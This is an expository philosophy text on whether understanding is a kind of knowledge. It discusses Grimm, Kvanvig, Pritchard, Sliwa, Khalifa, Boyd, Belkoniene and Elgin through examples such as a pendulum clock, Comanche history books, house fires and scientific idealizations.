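### What if things had been different?

Grimm uses James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to explain grasping, which many writers on understanding leave as a metaphor. To grasp how one thing depends on another is to be able to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?". Someone with this ability can anticipate how the thing to be explained would change if the factors that explain it changed. Brian Skyrms made the same point in terms of "wiggling" one variable and expecting another to wiggle in response.

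A slow clock provides a small example. A grandfather clock loses about 43 seconds a day, and a repairer tells Ruth and Omar that the length of the pendulum is to blame. Both believe him, and both can now state the cause correctly. Ruth knows nothing else about pendulums, not even whether this one is too long or too short. Omar knows how the length of a pendulum, L, determines the time it takes to swing there and back, T:

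T = 2π√(L/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, which is the same for every pendulum in the room. For small changes, the percentage change in T is half the percentage change in L. The clock loses 43 of the 86,400 seconds in a day, so each swing takes about 0.05 per cent too long, and the pendulum must be about 0.1 per cent too long. A pendulum for this kind of clock should measure about 994 millimetres, so the error is about one millimetre.

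Suppose someone asks what would happen if the repairer raised the weight by two millimetres. Ruth can only guess. Omar can say that the pendulum would then be a millimetre too short and the clock would gain about 43 seconds a day. He can also say that a pendulum four times as long would take twice as long to swing, and that fitting a heavier weight of the same size would make almost no difference, since weight does not appear in the formula. Knowing which changes would have no effect is also part of the ability, and the surgeon with the lemon juice lacked that knowledge.

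Omar doesn't need the formula to have some of this ability. A person who knew only that longer pendulums swing more slowly could predict that raising the weight would speed the clock up, but not by how much. Giving correct answers is also not quite the same as having the ability. If Ruth memorised the answers to twenty questions about the clock, she would do as well as Omar on those but would fail on a twenty-first unless she had begun to see how length and time are connected.

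What-if questions can also reveal that an account is wrong even if it never leads to a wrong result. Temp, for example, is always right about the temperature, but he would be wrong about how his thermometer would respond to an open window.

Grimm adds that this explanation of grasping helps show why people value understanding so highly. Someone who knows what an outcome depends on is in a good position to bring it about or prevent it. Omar can mend the clock, whereas Ruth might move the weight the wrong way.

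### Thicker beliefs

If grasping is more than assent, Grimm's account may seem to contradict itself, because knowledge is supposed to require only belief. He replies that beliefs vary in thickness. A thin belief is simply assent to a claim, while a thicker one also includes some grasp of why the claim holds.

Grimm models understanding on a priori knowledge, which does not rest on experience. A child who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 because a reliable adult told her so knows that it is true, but not a priori. For that, she would have to see for herself that it must be true. Someone who does see this believes the same necessary truth as the child and differs only in their attitude to it. Philosophers readily count a priori knowledge as knowledge, so Grimm thinks the extra element in understanding is no reason to deny that understanding is knowledge too.

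The comparison shows that a state can involve something like grasping and still be knowledge, but not that grasping is ever part of a belief. One could equally say that Omar has the same belief as Ruth, along with a separate ability to make predictions from it. Understanding would then be knowledge plus something else, which is roughly what Grimm's opponents think.

### What a person knows when she knows a cause

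In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), Grimm asks what it takes to know a cause. Knowing about the cause and the effect separately is not enough. A father may know that his son has hives and trouble breathing, and also that the boy has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two. The obvious remedy is to add the proposition that the boy is having the reaction because he ate the peanuts. On what Grimm calls the propositional model, which he finds in the work of David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim, knowing the cause is simply knowing that one thing happened because of another.

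Ruth and the driver with the dead gauges both know a proposition of that kind, so Grimm looks for a different model and returns to a priori knowledge. Someone who can't be bothered to add 207 and 86 trusts a calculator that gives 293. Telling him that this is a necessary truth would not help, because he could take that on trust too. According to Grimm, this person fails to see the necessity itself, that the sum could not have been anything else.

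Laurence BonJour had reached a similar view. He had assumed that a priori insight is always directed at propositions, until Paul Boghossian reminded him of Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first ones are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts it, but however many such premises Achilles adds, he still does not draw the conclusion, because accepting more propositions is no substitute for seeing that one thing follows from others.

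Grimm thinks the same is true of causes. A person who understands why something happened knows, primarily, a relation between things in the world, namely how changes in one would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. He calls this relation modal because it concerns what would happen in other circumstances as well as what actually happens. The proposition that one thing happened because of the other is secondary and describes what she has already grasped.

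This changes what is known. On the 2006 account, Ruth and Omar can believe the same proposition about the clock, though Omar believes it more thickly. On the later account, Ruth knows a truth about the clock, while Omar knows the dependence that makes it true. The change also explains why the pupil could not build up understanding from statements about the proof. Each statement gave him another proposition, but he needed to know something other than a proposition.

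It is harder to say what people grasp when they are mistaken. The man who blames the plug seems to see a connection, but the plug is not why the refrigerator stopped. In a footnote, Grimm suggests that the object of understanding may be a mental model of the relations we take to hold in the world. That allows for mistakes, but it moves the immediate object of understanding back into the mind, where Zagzebski had put it. The account then needs a separate requirement that the model match the world.

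Pritchard has criticised the parallel with a priori knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that people grasp a priori truths through rational insight, whereas they learn about causes from experience. Omar could not have learned by reflection alone that a pendulum's length affects how it swings. Grimm had already said that his account of causes doesn't depend on the parallel, so the criticism doesn't defeat the account. But it leaves him with little to say about the power of mind involved in grasping a cause, except what it enables people to do.

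Some explanations do not cite causes in the usual sense. Saint Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but his benevolence didn't bring about his goodness the way a spark brings about a fire. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, and a whole may have some property because of the properties of its parts. Grimm is happy to widen the word "cause" to cover these cases or to speak of dependence instead, and regards the choice as terminological. Understanding a subject such as chemistry is harder to explain, since people who understand chemistry do not seem to know what chemistry itself depends on. The best answer is probably Grimm's own earlier suggestion that a subject is like a system whose parts depend on one another, and that understanding it means grasping many of those dependences.

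### Knowing why on someone's word

The main objection to identifying understanding with knowledge of causes is that someone can gain this knowledge from testimony without gaining understanding. In an example of Pritchard's, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young son so. The boy believes his father, who is a reliable source. According to Pritchard, the boy now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no conception of how faulty wiring could cause a fire.

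In an example from Alison Hills, eating meat is wrong because of the way animals suffer on modern farms, and someone learns this from a trustworthy authority. That person may have no idea what to say about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. Hills thinks that understanding why something is so requires abilities such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Testimony can provide the knowledge without these abilities.

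In *Understanding and Knowing*, Sliwa (2014) breaks the argument from the fire into four premises, which together imply that knowing why is not enough for understanding why. Propositional knowledge, in these premises, is knowledge that something is the case. Pritchard and Hills accept all four premises.

| Premise | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| Father and son both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. | Sliwa, if the boy has no idea what faulty wiring is; Grimm leaves this open |
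| If they both know that, they have the same propositional knowledge about why it burned down. | Sliwa |
| If they have the same propositional knowledge about why it burned down, they both know why it did. | Grimm, who thinks that knowing why can take more than propositional knowledge |
| The father understands why it burned down and the boy does not. | Grimm and Sliwa, who both say that a boy who really knows the cause understands a little |

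Grimm distinguishes two ways the boy might take the news. He might just accept it and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he might see that the house would not have burned down if the wires had been sound. In the second case he knows the cause in Grimm's sense and has some understanding of the fire. The fire chief, who knows what about the wiring started the fire, has much more.

Grimm uses an example about onions to defend the idea that understanding comes in degrees. An ordinary cook understands why his eyes are watering, because he knows that chopping onions causes it. A chemist can also say which sulphur compounds the knife releases, and so can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect and that an onion without them would not. If the cook's ignorance of chemistry meant that he did not understand at all, the chemist's ignorance of the underlying physics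 would seem to mean that the chemist did not understand either, and hardly anyone would understand anything.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands the full mechanism, but Pritchard asks only for some conception of how the cause works. The cook also knows from chopping many onions that his eyes water when he chops them, whereas the boy has seen one fire and heard one phrase. Still, it is hard to say how much of a conception would be enough, which favours treating the difference as one of degree.

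The reply creates a problem for Grimm's own argument. A referee of the 2006 paper objected that the driver with the dead gauges does understand something, since he can tell that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. Grimm was sympathetic. He suggested that nobody can really assent to a claim of the form "A because of B" without some ability to answer what-if questions, and that a person without it would only be mouthing the words. In that case the driver either understands a little or does not fully believe his mechanic. But Grimm introduced him as someone who has the belief and lacks the understanding, to show that the two are different.

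Sliwa explains the difference between father and son entirely by what they know. Before the fire, the father knew that cables can fray, overheat and give off sparks. He also knew that people burn down houses for the insurance money or fall asleep holding cigarettes. When he learns that the wiring was at fault, he can therefore rule out arson, an unattended heater and a forgotten candle, and wonder whether the insulation had worn through. The boy may be able to rule out only arson. For all he knows, faulty wiring could involve the television exploding. They have learned different amounts from the same sentence, and on Sliwa's view understanding something better is simply knowing more about it. Testimony can then pass on understanding as well as knowledge, but how much the hearer gains depends on what he knew before.

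People say things like "John knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why", which seems to count against Sliwa. She answers that "knows why" can mean only that John knows a certain sentence is true, without knowing much about the fire. She also suggests that using the two words together raises the standard for "understands". Wilkenfeld and colleagues found that people require deeper explanations before saying that someone understands why than before saying that someone knows why, and concluded that understanding why is the stronger state. Their finding fits what Pritchard and Hills say, but it would also fit the view that both words describe degrees of knowledge and "understands" requires a higher degree.

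Grimm and Sliwa agree that understanding is knowledge, but disagree about whether knowing more propositions is ever enough for it. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, observes that the testimony cases show at most that understanding is not propositional knowledge, which Grimm already accepts. The cases are a greater threat to Sliwa's view. She can say that the pupil with the proof lacks some further piece of knowledge, but the teacher could apparently state that too, and the pupil could take it on trust. Ruth could likewise memorise the pendulum formula and be unable to use it. A defender of Sliwa's approach can require that the pieces of knowledge be well connected in the person's mind. This is sensible, but the requirement looks very much like grasping. That would not be a problem for Amber Riaz, who holds that grasping is just a way of knowing.

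Others deny that understanding consists of knowledge. In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira argues against Sliwa that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. *Is Understanding Reducible?* concedes that people who know more usually understand more, but argues against the view that only knowledge can add to understanding. In its main example, Annie, Brian and Carl all know that methane heats the planet and that it is wrong to support industries that harm the environment, but none of them yet connects methane with meat. Annie learns from a *New York Times* headline that the meat industry produces methane. Brian gets the same information from a conspiracy website that also carries stories about fake moon landings, and Carl reads nothing.

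Annie and Brian both conclude that eating meat is wrong for the same reason as supporting the petroleum industry, and they could explain it in the same way. They seem to understand the matter equally well, and better than Carl. But Brian's source is so unreliable that he does not know that the meat industry produces methane, so something short of knowledge appears to have improved his understanding. Sliwa's supporters can reply that he has gained no understanding at all. Grimm would agree, since he thinks that a bad source cannot provide understanding even when it happens to be right. Kvanvig would disagree, since he thinks that it makes no difference how someone came by her true beliefs.

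## Whether understanding can be lucky

Grimm and Kvanvig disagree about Brian and his conspiracy website because they disagree about whether it matters where a person's true beliefs came from. The answer bears on Grimm's claim that understanding is a kind of knowledge, because most epistemologists think knowledge excludes veritic luck. If understanding does not exclude it, people can sometimes understand what they do not know, and Grimm's claim is false.

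Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, reconstruct the argument as Kvanvig gave it in 2003:

1. Knowing a body of information involves knowing a number of the truths in it.
2. Knowing a truth requires a connection between mind and world that is not accidental.
3. Understanding does not require such a connection.
4. So someone can understand a body of information without knowing it.

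Few people dispute the first two steps, so the argument depends on the third.

### The Comanche case

The Comanches, a Native American people, dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century until the late nineteenth. Kvanvig imagines someone who has read about this and can answer any question on it correctly, from memory and without guessing. Ordinarily we would say she knows and understands this history. But suppose most books on the subject are full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer the accurate one she picked up. Almost any other book would have given her false beliefs. Kvanvig concludes that she doesn't know these facts, because her beliefs are true only by accident, but that she still understands why the Comanches dominated the plains.

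His reason is that once her beliefs are true, all that matters is "the internal seeing or appreciating of explanatory relationships". How she came by the beliefs makes no difference to whether she sees how they fit together, so she does understand the Comanches, even though she is lucky to.

Kvanvig treats an example of Richard Foley's in the same way. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a man with a vast stock of true beliefs. Foley thinks this Swampman would know a great deal. Kvanvig agrees that Swampman would be extraordinary, but says he would have understanding without knowledge.

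### An accurate hallucination and an exploding chestnut

Grimm gives two counterexamples to the third step. In one, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee, and he "sees" his dog bump into a table and a vase fall off and smash. At that moment, his real dog bumps into the real table in front of him and knocks off the real vase. Albert's beliefs are true and he connects them correctly, so he seems to meet all of Kvanvig's conditions, but Grimm thinks he still doesn't understand why the vase fell. The drug could just as easily have made him see a cat or a Frisbee hit the table, and he would have blamed that instead.

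One might object that a belief about a hallucinated dog is not about Albert's dog. Grimm therefore adds a version without drugs, which he credits to John Turri. Albert's roommate Stan wrongly thinks that he broke the vase himself during a rough night. To escape blame, he makes up a story that the dog broke it, which happens to be true. If someone believes him, they have a true explanation of why the vase broke but, according to Grimm, don't understand why it broke.

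The other counterexample is modelled on Henry and the barns. Becky watches a blacksmith bring his hammer down on a chestnut lying on an anvil. The chestnut flies apart as the hammer touches it, and she concludes that the blow shattered it. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the blacksmith is playing a trick. He heats the anvil so that the chestnut bursts, and times his swing so that the hammer only grazes it at that moment. This time he has forgotten to heat the anvil, so the blow does shatter the chestnut. Becky would have drawn the same conclusion from the trick and been wrong. Grimm says she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered.

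Albert is the more persuasive example. His luck is intervening, since the drug, not the dog, produces his belief. Becky watched the real cause at work, so her luck is environmental. Anyone who thinks, as Sosa does, that Henry knows he is looking at a barn has little reason to deny that Becky understands.

Albert also does fairly well by Grimm's own standard for grasping. He can say that the vase would have stayed put if the dog had missed the table, and that a heavier vase might not have fallen. So besides the ability to answer what-if questions, Grimm must require a secure connection between the person's beliefs and the facts, which Kvanvig considers unnecessary.

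### Good and bad sources

Kvanvig needs only one case of understanding without knowledge, and the Comanche reader might be one even if Albert and Becky don't understand. To examine her luck, Grimm distinguishes the source she used from the sources she could easily have used. A good source on a subject is more likely than not to give accurate information about it. A person is in a good information environment if most of the sources within easy reach are good. A traveller who asks the way at a crossroads where only one of a dozen people knows it is in a bad environment, even if he happens to ask that person.

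The table combines two charts that Grimm draws, one for Kvanvig's view and one for his own. It shows only what Kvanvig and Grimm each think is possible, since a person can fail to know or understand even with a good source in a good environment.

| Source used | Sources within reach | Kvanvig | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Mostly good | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
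| Good | Mostly bad | Understanding only | Knowledge* and understanding* |
| Bad | Mostly good | Understanding only | Neither |
| Bad | Mostly bad | Understanding only | Neither |

Grimm considers two kinds of bad book, one of which offers explanations. In his invented example, a book claims that the Comanches lived by barter, that barter made them competitive and cunning, and that these traits won them battles. Suppose all of this is true, but the author based the link between barter and cunning on a single society and never checked for other influences. Grimm says that this author does not understand why the Comanches dominated the plains, and he finds it hard to see how a reader could get understanding from an author who has none. He adds that if understanding were that easy to get, nobody would need the methods that historians and economists use to test explanations.

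The other kind of book states facts and leaves the reader to explain them. Kvanvig's view is more plausible here, because the reader makes the connections herself. If the author invented the facts and got them all right by chance, Grimm accepts that the reader has achieved something by piecing them together, but denies that she has understood the actual Comanches. He says the same about a book that lightning assembles out of swamp mud. Its reader may understand the logic of the story, or how things would go in some possible tribe.

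The starred cell covers what Grimm considers the best case for Kvanvig, in which an expert's book is surrounded by worthless ones. Grimm borrows an example from John Hawthorne. Six children each pick one of six books at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book has the right answer, and the others name cities such as Belgrade and Lisbon. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they choose the child whose book said Vienna rather than answering "none of them".

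Grimm's explanation is that the book's author was right for a good reason, even though the child was lucky to get that book. People would be much less willing to say that the child knows if the authors had all consulted a Ouija board. They would also be less willing if the child had already read twenty books full of false capitals and believed every word. The stars mark this dependence on detail. A good source in a bad environment only sometimes allows knowledge, and Grimm finds that the same details affect understanding. Grimm would be less inclined to say that the Comanche reader understood the Comanches if she had just accepted twenty worthless books about dinosaurs and space exploration. The two judgements change together in every cell, so he concludes that Kvanvig has not separated knowledge from understanding.

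This is a good reply to the Comanche case, but it makes Grimm's verdict on Becky harder to defend. If a child with the one good book out of six can know the capital of Austria, it is not obvious why Becky, who clearly sees a real hammer blow, cannot understand what it did. The difference may be that Grimm imagines her staying to watch the trick and repeatedly making the same mistake, like the child with the twenty false books.

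### Pritchard's house fires

Pritchard takes a position between Kvanvig's and Grimm's. He imagines someone, whom later writers call Nero, coming home to find his house in flames. Nero asks a fire officer about the cause, and she correctly tells him that a faulty breaker box started the fire. Nero doesn't realize that nearly everyone else there dressed as a fire officer is going to a costume party and would have given him a false answer. Pritchard says that Nero doesn't know why his house burned down, because he could easily have asked the wrong person. But he thinks Nero does understand why, since Nero has all the true beliefs he needs and got them in the right way.

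In another version, Nero asks one of the partygoers, who makes up an answer that happens to be correct. Pritchard says that Nero then neither knows nor understands. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard divides the Comanche case the same way: someone who reads a book of rumours that happen to be true does not understand the Comanches, but someone who takes the one reliable book from a shelf of otherwise unreliable books does.

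These verdicts follow from Pritchard's view that understanding is an achievement, meaning a success due to a person's own ability. Henry's good eyesight explains why he is right about the barn, even if the other barns nearby are fake, so his success is still an achievement despite the environmental luck. Intervening luck rules out an achievement because something other than ability explains the success.

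This explains why Albert seems so much worse off than the Comanche reader. But it works as an argument against Grimm only if people like Henry lack knowledge. If Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, Nero may also know what the real fire officer told him, and Nero's case no longer shows that understanding differs from knowledge.

### Learning from people who do not understand

Kevin Morris and Yasha Rohwer go further than Pritchard and argue that understanding can survive intervening luck as well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morris suggests that we hesitate to say the reader of the book of true rumours understands the subject because its writer does not, and we assume that nobody can gain understanding from someone who lacks it. Grimm relies on the same assumption when he discusses the author with the single sample, but Morris rejects it. The writer may lack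 understanding because he does not accept what he has written, while the reader does accept it.

The assumption does seem too strong. The encyclopedia describes a case, adapted from one of Jennifer Lackey's, in which a creationist teacher does not believe in evolution but teaches it reliably and to the highest professional standards. Her pupils can surely come to understand evolution, even if she doesn't. The example counts against Grimm's assumption, but it doesn't show that anyone can gain understanding from a book of lucky guesses, because it is no accident that what she teaches is true.

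Morris also suggests that people wrongly deny understanding in these cases because they rightly deny knowledge and do not distinguish the two in ordinary talk. Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, objects that calling this a mistake already assumes that understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

Rohwer (2014), in *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, observes that in the critics' cases everything the person believes about the subject comes from a bad source. Science is usually different, because researchers combine the work of many people. Suppose an epidemiologist explains an outbreak by combining results from five laboratories. Four of them did careful work, and the fifth invented its results, which happen to be correct. Her explanation depends on all five, so it could easily have been false, and she seems not to know that it is true. It is much less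 clear that she fails to understand the outbreak. Rohwer takes mixed cases like this as good evidence that understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

Brian's is another mixed case, since he added one fact from a bad website to things he already knew. Mixed cases are hard to judge because the person clearly understands something. Grimm could say that the epidemiologist understands whatever the four honest laboratories explained, and that this makes us more willing to credit the epidemiologist with understanding the rest. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether anything besides intuition could settle the disagreement between Rohwer and Pritchard, and there is no obvious candidate.

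### Judging explanations

Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, considers the attention to testimony a distraction. Pritchard agrees with Khalifa that understanding has to come from reliable abilities. Khalifa argues that if a person believes one thing explains another, the relevant ability must be telling correct explanations from incorrect ones. Someone with this ability considers several possible explanations, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and rejects those whose expected evidence is not found.

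Pritchard's description does not specify whether Nero can do any of this. Nero seems to have had a short conversation with a stranger in uniform, and he might have believed anything she told him. Khalifa compares two other people at a fire, Tommy and Mira. Tommy can tell real firefighters from fake ones but would believe any explanation a real one gave him. Mira can recognise a correct explanation whoever offers it, although she cannot tell which firefighters are real. She has the better claim to understand the fire, so a case meant to show lucky understanding should describe someone more like her.

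Khalifa also doubts that Nero's luck is environmental. Henry would have formed the same belief in front of a fake and been wrong. If Nero had asked a partygoer, he would have heard different testimony and so formed a different belief, perhaps that an arsonist was responsible. Khalifa likens him to a bystander who sees a bank robber's mask slip. Like the bank teller, the bystander has only evidential luck, so Nero may know the cause of the fire.

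The comparison is not quite fair. The bystander could easily have formed no belief about who the robber was, but he was in no real danger of forming a false one. Nero was in such danger, because almost anyone else he asked would have misled him. Boyd makes much the same point. Khalifa also counts only errors about the same proposition. On Pritchard's wider version of safety, a false belief about arson would count against Nero too.

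Khalifa describes a better test case, which does not involve testimony. Fiona, a firefighter, collects all the evidence anyone could extract from the embers of Nero's house and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. At the moment the box failed, a grounding wire also shorted, for unrelated reasons, but it did not cause the fire. If it had, Fiona would have found exactly the same evidence and still blamed the breaker box.

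Fiona's luck is environmental, and she has weighed the evidence herself. But Khalifa argues that a reliable judge of explanations must rule out rivals that could easily have been true, and she has not. Her colleague Keisha, who concludes only that one fault or the other caused the fire, is the more reliable judge. Scientists run controlled experiments to rule out such rivals.

Some readers will still feel that Fiona understands the fire. Khalifa can allow this because understanding comes in degrees. He adds that someone who could rule out the grounding wire would understand the fire better, so lucky understanding is at best an inferior substitute for knowing the explanation.

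### The only house of its kind

Boyd agrees that Nero and the Comanche reader are poor test cases, but for another reason. Knowing something means having a belief that meets certain conditions, so we ask whether that belief could easily have been false. But understanding something means grasping how several things are related, so we should ask whether that whole pattern could easily have failed to hold. Nero was lucky to hear the right cause, but luck played no part in how he then connected it with the rest, so Boyd is willing to say that Nero understands.

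In Boyd's own case, Claudius finds every house in his Roman neighbourhood on fire. He stops at Nero's, where a trustworthy electrician tells him that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Claudius works out that, without a working breaker box, the wires overheated and set fire to the wood around them. He is right, but officials have recently put a new kind of breaker box in every other house in the city. When the new ones fail, they give off sparks that ignite the flammable materials Romans store in their basements. If Claudius had stopped at Livia's house instead, he would have heard the same true report, drawn the same conclusion about the wires, and been wrong. Boyd concludes that Claudius does not understand even why Nero's house burned down.

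Boyd adds that people who understand something can explain similar cases, and Claudius would explain all his neighbours' fires incorrectly because he doesn't realise that Nero's house is an exception. A chess player who hears that a pawn captured "en passant", but doesn't know that pawns can do this only in very specific circumstances, hardly understands the move.

In *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, Belkoniene (2022) replies that Claudius could correctly explain any fire that really was like Nero's. Claudius is mistaken only about which fires those are. Physicists attributed the sharp diffraction patterns of crystals to the regular repetition of their atoms. In 1984 Shechtman and colleagues found similar patterns in quasicrystals, whose atoms do not repeat in this way. The explanation covered fewer materials than physicists had assumed, but they had not misunderstood ordinary crystals.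 Belkoniene says the same of Claudius, and of Becky, who understands the chestnut she saw and would be wrong only about others.

The crystal example shows that someone can understand a case while being wrong about how widely the explanation applies. It is less useful as an example of luck, because ordinary crystals are plentiful, whereas Claudius happened to stop at the only house in Rome for which his explanation was correct.

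Belkoniene also defends Fiona. In 2017 Khalifa gave her another colleague, Carmen, who considers the grounding wire and rules it out with extra voltmeter readings. Khalifa says that Carmen understands the fire better. Belkoniene answers that an experienced firefighter ought to have thought of the grounding wire, so Fiona may not even have been justified in blaming the breaker box. To remove this complication, Belkoniene supposes that officials have installed new grounding wires, which cannot short, in every house but Nero's. Fiona helped install some of them and cannot tell that Nero's house is different, so she reasonably ignores the wire. Carmen happens to know that the house still had the old wiring, and she takes the readings.

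Fiona's belief is still unsafe, but she knows as well as Carmen how an old grounding wire could start a fire and what a voltmeter would then show. Carmen has more true beliefs about the house and has ruled out a serious rival explanation, but Belkoniene denies that this gives her a better understanding of what actually caused the fire. That is plausible, though it is odd that Fiona, if asked whether the house would have burned with a sound breaker box, would correctly say no partly because she thinks the wiring was new.

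Belkoniene is less willing to attribute understanding in cases of intervening luck. In a model taken from Khalifa, a person with this kind of luck believes one correct explanation only because a different explanation is also correct. Belkoniene argues that such a person can understand, but not fully, because she has only half of the explanation. This argument does not apply to Albert, because the drug gave him the whole explanation about the dog and the vase.

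### What people say about the cases

Kvanvig and Grimm both appeal to intuitions about their examples. Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested the public's intuitions in five online experiments. Adults in the United States read a short story and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that its main character knew, or understood, something.

The first experiment used four versions of Becky's story. In the first, the hammer shatters the chestnut in the ordinary way. In the second, the heat shatters it, and Becky is wrong about the cause. In the third, the blacksmith swings a few milliseconds too early for his trick, so the blow is the cause. In the fourth, Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant and hallucinates exactly what is happening in front of her.

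| Participants | Story | Effect of luck on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | Becky; each person rates either knowledge or understanding | No reduction for the mistimed trick; ratings near the midpoint for the hallucination |
| 46 | The two lucky versions of Becky; each person rates both | High for the mistimed trick; near the midpoint for the hallucination |
| 80 | Swampman explains the orbit of Mercury | Slight reduction |
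| 82 | A reader picks the one accurate book on the Comanches | No significant reduction |
| 98 | A reader's book on the Comanches is an accurate hallucination | Reduction, except for knowing the history |

In the first three experiments, ratings of knowledge and understanding did not differ significantly, even in the second, where participants rated both and so might have noticed a difference more easily. In the two Comanche experiments, participants were somewhat more willing to say that the reader knew than that she understood. When her book's author had been hallucinating, they were less willing to say that she knew why the Comanches dominated the plains, that she understood why, or that she understood the history. Their willingness to say that she knew the history did not fall significantly. If anything, then, luck made participants less willing to attribute understanding than knowledge,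 the opposite of what Kvanvig predicted.

The results support Grimm's claim that judgements of knowledge and understanding vary together, but not his verdict on Becky, whom most people credited with both. They also raise doubts about a premise that Kvanvig and Grimm largely share, because participants were almost as willing to attribute knowledge to a man created by lightning as to one who had studied in the usual way.

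The samples were small, and the main conclusion rests on repeatedly failing to find a difference. The researchers also excluded many people who failed comprehension questions, 132 in the first experiment alone. Including them did not change the overall pattern, but that so many failed suggests the stories were hard to follow. Boyd also doubts that ordinary judgements about a case as complicated as Becky's are worth much.

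Even a perfect survey would not settle whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. People might attribute both in the same lucky cases even if they are different states, because neither excludes that sort of luck. Philosophers can also recommend a stricter concept than the ordinary one. Wilkenfeld and colleagues point out that either concept would be useful, since we sometimes want to pick out people who have the right answer now and sometimes people who would also be right in similar circumstances. But a philosopher who defends a verdict on Becky by claiming that everyone would agree with it needs to know whether people do.

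### A correct explanation by a bad route

Suppose a ship's surgeon in 1850 reads in a pamphlet that lemon juice prevents scurvy through an ingredient other than the acid, and that long heating destroys this ingredient. Its author made up the experiments it reports, but the explanation is correct. The surgeon believes the explanation and sees what follows from it, so he stops boiling the juice and refuses vinegar as a substitute.

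On Kvanvig's view, the surgeon understands why lemon juice works, wherever the pamphlet came from. Morris's defence leads to the same verdict. Grimm and Pritchard would say that the surgeon has a true explanation but does not understand it. They would disagree with each other if the pamphlet were honest but came from a pile of fraudulent ones. Pritchard would then credit the surgeon with understanding but not knowledge, while Grimm would credit him with both or neither, depending on the details. Rohwer's argument would support crediting the surgeon with understanding if he had combined the invented experiments with good evidence from elsewhere, such as Lind's trial.

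Khalifa would ask whether the surgeon can rule out the acid as the cure. If he can't, his understanding is inferior, but he could improve it by giving some patients pure citric acid and others fresh juice. Boyd would ask whether the surgeon's explanation would fail for other remedies he considers similar. Belkoniene would ask whether the surgeon had good reason to trust the pamphlet and whether he grasps how the cure depends on the ingredient, but not whether he could easily have been wrong.

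Suppose a ship's surgeon learns the correct explanation of why lemon juice prevents scurvy, but from a report of experiments that nobody performed. Philosophers disagree about whether he understands why the juice works. He would answer questions about it just as well as a colleague who learned the same explanation from real experiments, and his crew would be just as healthy. The two surgeons would differ if a pamphlet later blamed scurvy on tainted meat, because the colleague could reply with real evidence while the surgeon could cite only the made-up experiments.

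## Elgin's account: understanding without strict truth

Kvanvig, Grimm and Pritchard disagree about how a person may come by a correct explanation, but all three assume that someone who understands has one. Catherine Elgin rejects this assumption in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007). She argues that it fits neither how people talk about understanding nor contemporary science, because scientists understand much of the world through models they know to be false.

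Elgin argues against the view that understanding is factive, meaning that the propositions that make it up are true. Some philosophers require all of them to be true. Others, including Kvanvig, require only the central ones to be true, so a historian who misdates one raid can still understand the Comanches. Elgin thinks even the central propositions can be false.

### Models that scientists know to be false

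Science gives people an understanding of the natural world if anything does, yet it is full of deliberate inaccuracy. A review of Elgin's 2017 book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as points with mass but no size. Biologists often treat a population as infinitely large. In any real population, chance alone changes how common each variant of a gene is, which is called genetic drift. If there are 50 animals and a variant makes up half the copies of a gene, drift will typically move its share by about five percentage points in one generation. Among five million animals the typical change is less than a fiftieth of a point, and in an infinite population there would be none. Biologists can therefore imagine an infinite population to work out what other factors would do by themselves.

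Scientists expect better models to replace current ones, but they do not expect to do without models. Elgin argues from this that understanding is not factive. Known falsehoods are central to the best understanding anyone has, and removing them would often make it worse.

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that simplifications do more than help limited human minds cope with complicated nature. The example comes from Angela Potochnik, who does stress human limitations. Just before a drop falls from a tap, the water joining it to the tap is much longer than it is wide, so physicists can treat it as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The simplified equations show why different liquids have the same shape at the moment they break. Someone who solved the full equations for one drip would describe that drip more accurately, but the solution would not reveal that gravity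 is irrelevant or that other liquids behave the same way.

In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin (2018) adds that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand the patterns in moving fluids. Such a God would presumably know the patterns already, so the remark proves little, but it shows that Elgin sees models as more than a way to make up for human limits.

### Accepting without believing

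Elgin follows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in distinguishing belief from acceptance, and she does not recommend believing falsehoods. In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) explains that a person accepts a claim if she is willing and able to reason or act on it for cognitive purposes, such as finding something out. For example, physicists treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some problems and as a rigid shell for others. A physicist who believed both would be contradicting herself, but she can accept both because she uses each only where it works and never combines them.

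Acceptance suits the kind of understanding that interests Elgin most. Grimm's examples mainly concern single facts, such as why a refrigerator stopped. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, focuses more on objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject, such as the behaviour of gases. On her view, someone who understands a subject accepts a network of commitments that includes methods and standards of evidence as well as claims and models.

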